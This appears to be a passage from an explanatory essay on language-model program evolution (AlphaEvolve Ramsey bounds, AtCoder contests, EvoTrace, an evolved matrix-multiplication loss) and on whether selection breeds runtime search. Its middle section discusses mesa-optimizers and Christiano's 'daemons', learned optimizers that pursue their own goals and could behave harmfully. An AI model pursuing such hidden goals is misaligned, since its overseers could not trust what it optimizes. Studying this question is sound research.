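E = a × (number of triangles) + b × (number of independent sets of 13).

The program adjusts the weights a and b as it runs. If most of the violations are triangles, it raises a. Suppose removing an edge would destroy one triangle but create two independent sets of 13 vertices. With both weights at 1, the change raises E by 1, and late in the run the annealing would usually reject it. If the program has raised a to 3, the same change lowers E by 1, and the annealing accepts it. Changing the weights can get the search out of a local optimum without raising the temperature.

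When E reaches zero, the graph is valid and the program can try to add another vertex. The 60-vertex graph it eventually found raised the lower bound for R(3, 13) from 60 to 61.

### Nine new bounds from different starting points

Nagda and colleagues improved nine lower bounds in all:

| Ramsey number | Earlier bound | New bound | Starting point of the evolved search |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(3, 13) | 60 | 61 | Cyclic |
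| R(3, 18) | 99 | 100 | Cyclic |
| R(4, 13) | 138 | 139 | Algebraic |
| R(4, 14) | 147 | 148 | Cyclic |
| R(4, 15) | 158 | 159 | Algebraic |
| R(4, 16) | 170 | 174 | Cyclic |
| R(4, 18) | 205 | 209 | Cyclic |
| R(4, 19) | 213 | 219 | Cyclic |
| R(4, 20) | 234 | 237 | Cyclic |

AlphaEvolve also matched the best-known bounds in many other cases, including every one where mathematicians know the exact Ramsey number. The earlier bound for R(4, 18) came from bounds on other Ramsey numbers rather than a dedicated search, so it may have had more room for improvement.

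Nagda and colleagues sort the programs into four families by their starting points. The random family starts from random or empty graphs. The algebraic family starts from graphs used in number theory, such as Paley graphs, which join two numbers when their difference is a square in modular arithmetic. A third family starts from cyclic graphs. The hybrid family mixes several kinds of starting graph, and one of its programs also builds graphs that repeat the same pattern at different scales.

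Random starts were enough for small cases such as R(3, 5) and R(4, 5), where the evolved programs are ordinary simulated annealing. Of the nine new bounds, seven came from searches that started with cyclic graphs and two from searches that started with algebraic ones, which suggests that for large graphs much of the work is finding a good starting graph.

The programs also differ in what they do after the start. The program for R(4, 16) searches only cyclic graphs. Since a cyclic graph looks the same from every vertex, the program can check whether the whole graph is valid by checking the surroundings of one vertex. The program for R(4, 18) first finds the largest cyclic graph it can, then breaks the symmetry by adding vertices.

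The program for R(4, 13) starts from an algebraic graph with 127 vertices and enlarges it by copying the connections of an existing vertex and flipping about 5 to 15 percent of them. It ranks possible changes with a quick estimate and counts violations exactly only for the most promising ones. After 500 steps without progress, it makes a few random changes and continues from there.

Some operations have names that overstate what they do. For example, a step called "Quantum Teleportation" in the program for R(4, 19) replaces two distances in a cyclic graph with their sum and difference. Nagda and colleagues had Gemini 3 write the descriptions of the evolved programs and then checked them against the code.

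For the two smallest cases, R(3, 3) and R(3, 4), AlphaEvolve wrote out graphs that the language model had memorized. These programs store their answers instead of searching for them, as does the program that prints the centers of five circles.

It is harder to judge how new the evolved methods are. The program for R(4, 13) starts from the same algebraic graph as the search behind the previous record, but then uses different methods. For R(4, 10), where AlphaEvolve only matched the record, Nagda and colleagues found nothing in the literature like the evolved search. However, many earlier records have no published algorithm to compare with, and the paper does not compare old and new methods with equal computing time. There is strong evidence that one outer loop can produce successful searches for many cases, but weaker evidence that each search is better than what an expert would have written.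 The programs also seem specific to their own cases, and Nagda and colleagues found that success on one Ramsey number did not carry over to another.

### Searching within a few seconds

In the Ramsey work, the goal is to find a graph, and nobody needs to run the program again afterward. In programming contests, by contrast, the organizers run each submitted program on inputs that the contestants have not seen. A stored answer is useless there, so the program has to search during the timed run.

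The Japanese company AtCoder runs one of the largest series of this kind, the AtCoder Heuristic Contest. Each contest lasts about four hours or one to two weeks and typically attracts about a thousand people. The problems are hard optimization tasks like those of Hash Code, and the submitted program usually has 2 to 10 seconds per input.

One past problem gives the program 1,000 food orders, each with a restaurant and a customer on a map. The program must choose 50 of them and plan a route that starts and ends at the office and visits each restaurant before its customer. A route of length T earns 100,000,000 / (1,000 + T) points, so shortening a route from 4,000 to 3,000 raises its score from 20,000 to 25,000. The program has 2 seconds for each of 100 inputs, and failing on any one reduces the total score to zero.

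An annealing program for this task might start from any valid route, then swap one order for another or move a stop to an earlier place in the route. It can test two million changes if each test takes one microsecond, but only 200,000 if each takes ten. Efficient code therefore matters as much as a good choice of changes. The program must also track elapsed time so that it can return its best route in time.

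*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 past contests into a test for AI systems. It also introduced ALE-Agent, which uses language models to write and improve contest programs. The agent's outer search builds a tree of programs by repeatedly picking a promising program and generating several new versions of it at once. The prompts include advice about simulated annealing and beam search, which builds solutions step by step and keeps several of the best partial solutions at each step.

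Imajuku and colleagues tested these additions on ten of the problems, with four hours for each. They measured performance on AtCoder's scale, on which human contestants averaged 1,260 across all 40 problems.

| Version of ALE-Agent | Short contests | Long contests | Overall | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,121 | 1,213 | 1,167 | $7.64 |
| With advice on search methods | 1,448 | 1,079 | 1,264 | $11.12 |
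| With advice and the wider tree search | 2,285 | 1,474 | 1,879 | $100.33 |

The advice on search methods helped in short contests but not in long ones, although with only five problems of each kind, the difference could be partly chance. The wider tree search brought the largest gain but multiplied the cost by nine. The full agent generated about 1,000 programs per problem, so it is unclear whether the gain came from a better outer search or just a bigger one.

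Imajuku and colleagues found that AI systems did best on problems that suit simulated annealing. Short contests often pose such problems, while long ones tend to need insights that people develop over days. The results come from language models of early 2025, and contest performance has improved greatly since.

ALE-Agent has also competed against people in live contests. Sakana AI, the company behind the agent, reported in *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* that it came 21st among more than 1,000 human contestants in May 2025. Sakana AI also reported that the agent won a four-hour contest against 804 people that December, with 4,773 calls to two language models and a cost of about $1,300.

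The winning program does a lot of search in a few seconds. The task was to plan the growth of a factory over 500 steps. Some machines make apples, others make the machines that make apples, and so on, and at each step the program chooses which machine to upgrade. The program first runs a greedy algorithm several times with random variations to get a range of overall plans. In these runs it treats machines that are not yet working as already valuable, because the greedy algorithm would otherwise neglect upgrades that help only later.

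It then improves the plan by simulated annealing. Small changes alter one step or swap two steps. It is hard to move from one overall strategy to another through small changes alone, because a plan halfway between two strategies is often worse than either. The program therefore also has three kinds of large change, each of which uses the greedy algorithm to rebuild a big part of the plan. Sakana AI's analysis found that these large changes contributed significantly to the score. A fast simulation of the factory and tables of precomputed values let the program test more plans in the time available.

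The contest's organizers had expected programs to compare several overall plans first and then use annealing for the details. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests at AtCoder, noted that the human runner-up also used large changes. He thought ALE-Agent had probably won because it rebuilt the plan in more varied ways. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, was impressed by the annealing but thought people still did better on the greedy part.

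At the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational contest for the best competitors, an OpenAI model came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak in the heuristic division. In July 2026 an OpenAI system won the division by a wide margin, on a problem that the organizers had chosen to favor people. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) quotes Dębiak's guess that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score. According to the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the final ranking used new inputs that were not part of the provisional ranking, so the winning program could not have been tuned to them.

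The next day, OpenAI's system also won the algorithm division, which requires exact solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described that system as a model without internet access, plus a small amount of code for spending more computation on each problem.

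## Why selection favors programs that search

A contest program has to search while it runs because its inputs are new. On many other tasks, a stored answer or a rule could score just as well, yet the surviving programs often search. Selection by score may favor programs that search, but people may also have asked for search or put it in the starting program, and language models may write it by default. The theoretical arguments cover only selection, and most of the evidence doesn't separate its effect from those of the other causes.

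### Varied tasks and short programs

Whether a program benefits from runtime search depends first on the task. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a few rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a program gains nothing by searching. In chess or Go, almost every position is new, and the best programs they knew of used a tree search built in by people. A search only has to find a good move for the current position, while a stored rule has to work for every position that might arise.

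They turn this idea into a small model. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so picking one candidate out of 1,024 takes ten bits. The outer search has P bits to spend, and the task has N instances that each need a completely different answer. Building a program that can do x bits of searching on any instance costs f(x) bits. The outer search spreads the rest over the N instances, so the total for each instance is

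(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose that each bit of runtime search reduces the outer search by 50 bits, so that f(x) = 50x. The total is then P/N + x(1 − 50/N). Each additional bit of runtime search adds 1 bit per instance and removes 5 bits per instance when there are 10 instances, but only 0.05 when there are 1,000. Runtime search increases the total when there are more than 50 instances.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its most doubtful assumption is that the instances have nothing in common. If one rule works for all of them, the outer search needs to find the rule only once, and the advantage of runtime search shrinks or disappears.

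In program evolution, f(x) is probably small, because language models are trained on many examples of optimizers and calling one from a software library takes a line or two of code. The break-even point may then be as low as a single instance, which would explain why runs that pack one fixed number of circles still produce optimizers.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a preference for short programs can favor programs that search. Suppose the task is to find a path through one long, complicated maze. A program that lists every turn would be longer than a general procedure for solving mazes. An outer search that prefers short programs may therefore find the general procedure, even if it tests programs on only that one maze.

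They also describe two conditions that work against runtime search. First, an outer search that improves programs in small steps may never reach an optimizer, because a partly written optimizer is often no better than none. This obstacle is much weaker when a language model can write a complete optimizer in one edit. Second, when the skeleton already searches, the evolved part has less to gain by searching. FunSearch's cap set functions, which only assign priorities, fit this pattern.

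### A table of answers compared with a search loop

The two arguments have to be weighed against running time. Suppose the task is to place five equal circles in a rectangle whose proportions differ from one instance to the next. One program stores an answer for every rectangle, and another runs the annealing loop on the rectangle it receives.

An answer consists of ten coordinates of about ten characters each, so the table grows by about 100 characters per instance. The search program, including its `radius` function, is about 1,000 characters long however many instances there are. Suppose that looking up an answer takes one microsecond, and that the search makes 100,000 moves at ten microseconds each, or one second in all.

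| Instances | Length of table | Length of search program | Total time, table | Total time, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 characters | 1,000 characters | 1 microsecond | 1 second |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 microseconds | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 millisecond | 17 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 100 million | 1,000 | 1 second | 12 days |

The search program is shorter once there are more than ten instances, but the table is a million times faster at every size. An outer search that penalized length would favor the search program, and one that penalized time would favor the table. Hubinger and colleagues expect these penalties to have the same effects on learned optimizers in general.

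Most evaluators in program evolution score only the answer and stop any program that exceeds a time limit. If the limit is 100 seconds per instance, a packing program that searches for one second can do so without penalty. If the limit is a tenth of a second, the same program has time for only 10,000 moves and may return a poor packing.

The calculation also leaves out the work of finding the answers that fill the table. A language model that has not memorized ten coordinates will struggle to write them out accurately. The search program computes them on the evaluator's processor, so the language model does not have to supply them. This may be the strongest reason for selection to favor search in these systems, and it applies even to a single instance.

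The Ramsey results of Nagda and colleagues fit this explanation. The two graphs that AlphaEvolve recalled from the language model's memory are small. The one for R(3, 3) has 5 vertices and 10 pairs to specify, and the one for R(3, 4) has 8 vertices and 28 pairs. The evolved programs searched for the larger graphs, including the record graph for R(3, 13), which has 60 vertices and 1,770 pairs. No model could have memorized that graph because nobody had found it yet.

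The same results limit the claim that search generalizes, because the programs did not succeed on other Ramsey numbers even in fairly long runs. Each program had evolved on a single Ramsey number, so the outer search did not select for general methods over specialized ones.

### Can the smallest circuit contain an optimizer?

If a penalty on running time discourages search, a strong enough penalty might exclude it. Theorists have studied this idea using Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates with fixed wiring. Because these circuits have no loops, a program that repeats a step 100,000 times becomes a circuit with 100,000 copies of that step. A table with a million answers also becomes a large circuit, because the circuit must contain every answer. A penalty on circuit size therefore discourages both long computations and large amounts of stored data.

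In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", his term for an optimizer that has its own goals and solves the problem only because doing so serves them. He suspected that it cannot, because a daemon has to work out whether it should solve the problem, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just solve it. Hubinger and colleagues later made a broader conjecture, which they called speculative, that the smallest circuit for a problem cannot be a mesa-optimizer of any kind.

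A commenter on Christiano's post gave a simple counterexample. Suppose the problem is to take a description of any small computer program and output the first steps of its run. The smallest circuit that solves this problem must be able to simulate every such program, including those that pursue goals. But in this case the optimizer is part of the input, and Christiano had already expected that any theorem would have to exclude problems with an optimizer built into them.

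A more general construction avoids this weakness. It has four steps.

1. Take a set of varied tasks, such as classifying images from examples supplied with the input. Assume that the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B on these tasks works by learning: it searches for a rule that fits the examples, then applies that rule.
2. Combine the tasks into a single task, which begins by drawing one of them at random with equal probability.
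3. The expected score on the combined task equals the average score on the original set. The smallest circuit that scores at least B on the combined task is therefore the same circuit as before, and it still searches.
4. If the search finds a rule with harmful behavior for even one of the original tasks, the smallest circuit for the combined task also behaves harmfully.

The construction works because a small circuit can find a rule that is large and slow. A penalty on the circuit limits how much computation the search uses but doesn't directly restrict what it can find. A later commenter on Christiano's post called the argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question.

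As an argument that selection favors search, the construction is circular, because its first step assumes that the smallest circuit searches. A circuit with the right answers or shortcuts wired in has no need to search, and for a short list of instances it is plausibly smaller than one that does. This is less plausible for a task such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where there are too many possible inputs to store and a circuit that follows the slope downhill may be close to the smallest that works.

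Christiano's intuition also covers few of the optimizers that evolved programs contain. In the discussion, he distinguished optimizers that solve the problem as a means to some further goal from those that pursue something that happens to lead to a good solution, and said his argument plausibly applies only to the first kind. A circle-packing program that minimizes overlap is of the second kind. It doesn't reason about whether to pack the circles well, so there is no such reasoning to remove to make a smaller circuit.

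### What the recorded runs show

The theory predicts more runtime search when tasks vary, answers are hard to store, and running time is plentiful. Testing this requires a record of whole runs, including the programs that failed. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) introduces such a record, EvoTrace, which covers 121 runs and 10,672 programs from four open-source systems and five language models. Each run had 100 iterations on one of six mathematical problems in Python or ten AtCoder contest problems in C++.

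They used a language model to label each edit with one or more of nine types. About two thirds of the edits have at least two labels.

| Edit type | What the edit does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numbers only | A new cooling rate for simulated annealing |
| Local refinement | Improves a routine without changing its role | A bonus for positions at the boundary in a scoring formula |
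| Architectural change | Replaces a core part with a different method | A formula in place of a scan over many options |
| Composition | Adds a component beside the existing ones | A swap move for an existing search over plans |
| Efficiency | Produces the same result at lower cost | A partial sort in place of a full one |
| Bug fix | Corrects a defect | A check for a failed calculation |
| Pruning | Removes a component | Deletion of a final optimization phase |
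| Refactor | Rearranges code without changing its behavior | A definition moved to an earlier line |
| External dependency | Adds or removes a software library | The introduction of the JAX and Optax libraries |

Changes to numbers were the most common, but edits that added or removed a library were the most likely to help. Their odds ratio for raising the score was 3.58, compared with 1.61 for efficiency edits and 1.55 for architectural changes. An odds ratio compares the odds of success for edits with a given label to the odds for edits without it. For example, if other edits raised the score 20 percent of the time, a ratio of 3.58 would mean library edits raised it about 47 percent of the time.

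This result is suggestive because a library is an easy way to add a powerful optimizer. But the label also covers libraries unrelated to optimization, and it covers removals as well as additions. Only 104 edits, about one percent of the total, had the label, and it was the only one that Pelleriti and colleagues singled out as a failure when they checked the language model's labels against a human's. None of the nine types identifies edits that add a search to a program that had none.

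Their most striking example is an edit that raised the score by 0.991 in a run on a problem about functions. The edit replaced a three-line file containing a comment that asked the user to paste the original program there. The new program used JAX, a library that can compute gradients, and Optax, which supplies gradient-based optimizers, to adjust a function made of 600 pieces over 40,000 gradient steps. Because the old file had no working code, the gain cannot show that an optimizer beats a working program without one.

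EvoTrace also gives little sign of a preference for short programs. On the mathematical tasks, the best program at the end of a run typically had 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On the contest problems, where the starting programs were already long, length hardly changed. If these systems favor search, the main reason is probably not that search code is compact.

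### Rules instead of searches

Selection can also remove a search. In one of the contest problems in EvoTrace, the program is given a number of messages and a noise level and must choose how large a graph to use for encoding the messages. An early version estimated a score for every graph size from 4 to 100, plus a few sizes under a second encoding method, and chose the best. An edit replaced part of this scan with a rule derived in advance, which for example used 4 vertices for the second method when there were 11 messages or fewer. The contest score rose by 13.7 million points, but on hidden inputs the best program from that system rated no better than the starting program.

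The deletion of an optimization phase in the table above is a similar case, in which selection shifted computing time from one search to another. The program was looking for points in a triangle such that no three of them form a small triangle. It still searched by simulated annealing after the edit, which also lengthened each annealing run from 250,000 to 280,000 steps, and its score rose by 0.067.

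The rule for choosing tile sizes that Novikov and colleagues evolved for Google's chips is weaker evidence. It spares engineers a runtime search, but it replaced an older rule written by experts, not a search. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real users, let AlphaEvolve measure candidate rules on half of them, and kept the other half for testing. The resulting rule cut Gemini's total training time by one percent. A single rule could serve many shapes because the shapes had enough in common, contrary to the assumption in Hubinger and colleagues' model. But Novikov and colleagues set out to find a rule and report no comparison with a search, so the result is little help in judging whether selection would have favored a rule or a search.

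Novikov and colleagues also hypothesize that the best kind of program depends on how symmetric the best solutions are. They expect constructors to do well when the solutions are highly symmetric, because a short rule can describe the whole object, and tailored search programs to do better when there is little symmetry. The results of Xing and colleagues are consistent with this, since a rule with two rings of points did best on one task and optimizers did best at packing 26 circles of different sizes. The Ramsey programs are a mixed case because many of them still had to search, but used symmetric graphs to make the search smaller.

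### Four sources of runtime search

A search in a surviving program can come from four places, and more than one may contribute.

The prompt may explicitly ask for a search, as in AlphaEvolve's search mode. This makes search mode an example of meta-optimization, but weak evidence that search emerges when nobody requests it. Hints in the prompt can have a similar effect. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reproduces the standard circle-packing prompt of ShinkaEvolve, one of the systems in EvoTrace. The prompt describes the optimization routine as critically important and names a library to use. ShinkaEvolve reached its best-known result in all three runs with this prompt, compared with one of three runs with a prompt that contained minimal advice.

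Even the minimal prompt was not neutral, because it described the model as an expert in numerical optimization and allowed the program to run for up to 300 seconds. A programmer given the same instructions would probably write an optimizer too.

The initial code may already search, as it did in Sander's circle-packing run and in AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication. In those cases selection did not introduce the search, but it could still shape it. One of the improved matrix programs took 15 successive edits, which changed the optimizer, added random noise, and rewrote the quantity that the program minimizes.

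A language model may write an optimizer because programmers usually solve such problems that way. The Ramsey runs started from an empty graph, so the search procedures in the resulting programs did not come from the starting code. They could have come from the model's tendency to write optimizers, from selection, or from instructions, since Nagda and colleagues aimed to evolve search algorithms.

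Language models' habits vary with the task. When Gideoni and colleagues asked for as many spheres as possible that all touch a central sphere, the models often wrote down the positions directly, at least at first. Habits also vary with the model and the format of its edits. On one contest problem in EvoTrace, the share of changed lines that only restored an earlier line with different numbers ranged from 2 to 44 percent. The 2 percent came from a model that rewrote whole programs, and the same model's share was 20 percent when it wrote edits instead.

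Programs that search may score higher and so leave more descendants. For example, an optimizer appeared partway through one of Xing and colleagues' runs, and every later champion kept it. But selection could keep the optimizer only after the language model had generated it.

### How much selection adds

If language models write good search programs from the start, repeated selection might contribute little. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with two simple methods. The first asks the model for up to 2,000 programs independently and keeps the best. The second generates 20 programs, shows the model three chosen at random from those that ran without errors, and asks for 20 more. It starts again after ten generations. Neither method favors high-scoring programs as parents.

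They compared independent sampling and a method with random parents against ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work, using the same prompts and $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the method with random parents did so on six. For the 26 circles, the score, which is the sum of the radii, was 2.632 with independent sampling, 2.63590 with random parents and 2.63598 with ShinkaEvolve. In the runs of Xing and colleagues, programs with an optimizer came close to such scores, while layouts in simple rows fell far short. Independent sampling therefore very likely produced optimizers without any evolution.

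On ten contest problems, with 50 programs for each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. ShinkaEvolve also differs from them in other ways, such as making partial edits and sometimes using cheaper models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how parents are chosen. The simple methods also still use selection, because they pick the best of all the programs at the end. If programs that search score higher, that one choice is enough to favor them.

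Novikov and colleagues found a larger benefit from evolution. When they gave AlphaEvolve's language model the same initial program every time, the results were clearly worse than the full system's, both on matrix multiplication and on the problem of how many spheres can touch a central sphere. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, while the best of the simple methods reached 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, but the gap also makes sense if this problem requires many improvements that build on one another.

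EvoTrace allows a different test, which separates a program's structure from its settings. Pelleriti and colleagues write a program as p = s(θ), where s is the code with its adjustable numbers left open and θ is the list of those numbers. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a language model pick out up to eight numbers in each. They then tuned these numbers over 24 trials per program using Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next values to try. They define the tuning gap as the difference between the final score of the evolutionary run and the best score from tuning.

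Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs, left 8 unchanged and made 6 worse. It matched or exceeded the run's final score in 13 of the 15 cases where the two were compared. In the most extreme case, evolution had reached 0.521 on a triangle problem, and tuning an earlier program from the same run reached 0.886. Late in these mathematical runs, evolution was therefore mostly doing work that 24 trials of an ordinary tuning method could do. Any search procedure that mattered was usually in place by then. The results don't show how it got there, because the programs from the middle of a run had already been through selection.

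Two further measurements suggest that the language model also contributes much of the progress in the early stages. The final program was typically only six edits away from the starting program in mathematical runs and four in contest runs. Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 points where a run had set a new best score and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, but they typically recovered 76 percent of its score. Selection still contributed, because the prompts contained earlier programs it had preserved, but the model could often reproduce most of the gain without further selection.

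### An experiment that would separate the sources

A controlled experiment would vary the prompt, the starting program and the choice of parents one at a time, and count how many of the resulting programs search when they run. The language model, evaluator and number of programs would stay the same. A neutral prompt would describe the task and the form of the answer, without mentioning optimization or a generous time limit.

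| Prompt | Starting program | Choice of parents | Source it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Returns a trivial answer | Random | The model's habits |
| Neutral | Returns a trivial answer | By score | Selection, by comparison with the first row |
| Neutral | Searches | Random | The starting program, by comparison with the first row |
| Asks for a search | Returns a trivial answer | Random | The prompt, by comparison with the first row |

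If, for example, 60 percent of the programs searched in the first condition and 85 percent in the second, habit would account for the 60 percent and selection for the other 25 points. The count would have to include every program, because the champion alone cannot show how common search was before selection. Repeating the experiment with one instance and with a thousand, and with short and long time limits, would also test the theory. Under the model of Hubinger and colleagues, selection should add more search as the number of distinct instances grows, and under the argument about running time, it should add less as the time limit shrinks.

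Gideoni and colleagues came close to the first two conditions, because they used the same prompts to compare random parents with parents chosen partly by score. But they compared the programs' scores without counting how many programs searched, and their minimal prompt already pointed toward optimization. EvoTrace stores the full code of its programs along with the prompts and parents behind them, so researchers could start by counting the programs that search in existing runs.

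## The objective written in the code

When a surviving program runs its own search, its behavior depends on what it searches for. In the circle-packing loop, the short function `radius` defines this objective. Most evolved optimizers have a similar function, which takes a candidate and returns a number to raise or lower. The outer search can rewrite this function unless it is part of the skeleton, so the inner objective may change many times during a run even though the evaluator stays the same.

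The program that AlphaEvolve evolved for multiplying matrices is a well-documented example, because Novikov and colleagues printed the changes line by line.

### Matrix multiplication as a search problem

The usual way to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices A and B takes eight multiplications. Each of the four entries of the result is a sum of two products, such as

c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Two of his products are

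p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

The sum of p₁ and p₂ is c₁₂, because the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel. That alone saves nothing, but p₁ is also used in c₂₂ and p₂ in c₁₁, so computing the whole result takes one fewer product. The method needs more additions, but this matters little for large matrices, where the entries are themselves large blocks and multiplying two blocks takes far longer than adding them.

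Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices the usual way takes 64 multiplications. Strassen's method takes 7 × 7 = 49, because it can be applied first to each matrix as a 2 by 2 arrangement of blocks and then to the 2 by 2 blocks themselves. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Earlier methods with fewer than 49 either worked only in special number systems, such as arithmetic with just 0 and 1, or could not be applied to blocks.

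To search for such a method, a program has to represent it as numbers. A method with R products consists of three tables. U gives the coefficient of each entry of A in each product, V does the same for B, and W gives the amount that each product contributes to each entry of the result. The method is correct if, for every i, j and k,

U_i1·V_j1·W_k1 + … + U_iR·V_jR·W_kR = T_ijk,

where T_ijk is 1 if entry k of the result should contain the product of entry i of A and entry j of B, and 0 otherwise. For 4 by 4 matrices, i, j and k each run from 1 to 16, so there are 4,096 equations. A method with 48 products has 3 × 16 × 48 = 2,304 numbers to find. Mathematicians call the three-dimensional table T a tensor, the solution a decomposition of it, and the number of products the rank.

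### The score and the loss

The evaluator ran each evolved program on several matrix sizes, from several random starting points (seeds). For each size, it recorded the lowest rank the program reached and the share of seeds that reached it. It also rounded every number in a decomposition to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that numerical error could not make a wrong method look right.

Gradient descent cannot follow this score, because a small change to one of 2,304 numbers almost never changes the rank. The starting program therefore minimized something smoother, the reconstruction loss

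‖T − T̂‖²,

where T̂ is the tensor that the current tables produce. The loss and the score can disagree. Tables full of numbers like 0.37 may satisfy every equation exactly, for a loss of zero, and still fail once the evaluator rounds them.

Over 15 successive edits, evolution turned the loss into

L = ‖T + ε − T̂‖² + w(t)·D + μ·S.

The noise ε is a small random number added to each entry of the target. Its typical size is at most 0.01, and the program draws it while computing the loss. According to the comment in the code, the noise is there for robustness. It can also help a search escape a shallow local optimum.

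D measures how far the entries of the three tables are from integers and half-integers. It addresses the problem with 0.37 by pulling the entries toward values that rounding changes little. Novikov and colleagues asked for near-integer solutions in the prompt, so the outer search didn't have to discover that such a term was needed.

S is the average squared size of the entries, with a weight μ of at most 0.01. The comment mentions only stability, but penalizing large values also has a mathematical justification. Some tensors can be approximated arbitrarily closely with fewer products than an exact method needs, provided that the entries grow without limit. A search that minimized only the reconstruction loss could therefore keep reducing the loss by enlarging the entries, without ever reaching an exact method.

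Evolution also added a step that replaces values in the tables with random ones, with a probability of up to 20 percent. The comment describes this as encouraging exploration, but the step's effect is much milder, because the code computes T̂ before the replacement and the random values reach only D and S. A replaced entry no longer depends on its original value, so the two penalties don't affect that value during that step.

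The weight w(t) is the product of two factors that change during the run. The first rises steadily from zero to a maximum of at most 0.1. The second starts each quarter of the run at 1 and falls until the quarter ends. If the maximum is 0.1 and the second factor falls to zero, the weight is 0.025, 0.05 and 0.075 at the start of the second, third and fourth quarters, and close to zero at the end of every quarter.

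The program's ranking of candidates therefore changes as it runs. Suppose one candidate has a reconstruction loss of 0.010 and a D of 0.10, and a second has a loss of 0.012 and a D of 0.02. Leaving out the other terms, the first is better when the weight on D is zero. When the weight is 0.075, the totals are 0.0175 and 0.0135, so the second is better. The Ramsey program for R(3, 13) also changed its weights as it ran, but with any positive weights its total was zero exactly when the graph was valid.

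### A mistake in plain sight

D appears to contain an error. For each complex entry, the code adds the distance to the nearest integer and the distance to the nearest half-integer, meaning any multiple of ½. For the half-integer distance, it computes separate distances for the real and imaginary parts and keeps the smaller, so the result is zero even if only one part is a multiple of ½.

| Entry | Half-integer distance in the code | Integer distance |
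|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 + 0.2i | 0.2 | 0.36 |

A real number has an imaginary part of 0, which is a multiple of ½, so its half-integer distance is always zero. This leaves only the integer distance, which is largest at exactly 0.5. The term therefore pushes real entries away from half-integers, although the evaluator accepts them and, according to the comment above the code, the term encourages them.

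The program found the 48-product method anyway. The loss only guides the search, so a flawed loss can waste computing time or cause the program to miss solutions, but the evaluator still rejects any incorrect decomposition.

Code outside the loss also influences the entries. Evolution replaced the optimizer with one that shrinks all entries slightly at every step, which has much the same effect as the penalty S but is in a different function. Other new code then reduces the part of any entry above a threshold to a tenth of its size. The threshold rises and falls every 2,000 steps, and its lowest value is at most 0.5. At that point an entry of 1 becomes 0.55 or less, even though D is then pulling it toward 1. Someone who read only the loss would expect entries to settle on integers, because the code that periodically moves them away is elsewhere.

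The program draws its settings, including the weights, at random from ranges, so different runs of the same code can minimize different versions of L. Evolution also rewrote these ranges, and the number of settings grew from 2 to 13.

AlphaEvolve did clearly worse when it could evolve only the loss, so a better loss was not enough by itself. Novikov and colleagues report this comparison as a curve averaged over all the matrix sizes and three runs, with no separate result for 4 by 4 matrices. They did not try evolving everything except the loss, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from rewriting the objective.

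### Later work on 4 by 4 matrices

The record for ordinary numbers is still 48 multiplications, but the method has improved. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, transformed AlphaEvolve's decomposition into one that uses only rational numbers and works in any number system where one can divide by 2. They also point to an earlier announcement of a similar result, which weakens AlphaEvolve's claim to be first. Their version needed 315 additions and other simpler operations besides the 48 multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, reduced that count to 204. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, the record is 47 multiplications.

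It is not known whether 47 products are enough for complex numbers. Agarwal (2026) proved in *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* that any shorter method must differ from one known 48-product method in at least 13 of its products, counting changes in how a product enters the result. A search that starts from that method and replaces a few products at a time therefore cannot shorten it in a single move, although it might reach a shorter method by passing through longer ones.

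Mathematicians compare methods for multiplying very large n by n matrices by the exponent ω in n^ω, which describes how the number of operations grows with n. Using a 48-product method repeatedly gives an exponent of about 2.79. OpenAI proved in 2026 that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an explicit algorithm, though its constants are too large for practical use. In November OpenAI published a manuscript arguing that the exponent can't be lower than 9/4, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026). The manuscript argues that multiplying n by n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 4 this bound is only 12, so even if correct, it doesn't settle whether 47 products are enough.

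### Objectives inside neural networks

A patient reader who knows complex numbers can find the flaw in D, but it has taken whole research projects to find out whether a neural network searches at all, let alone what it searches for.

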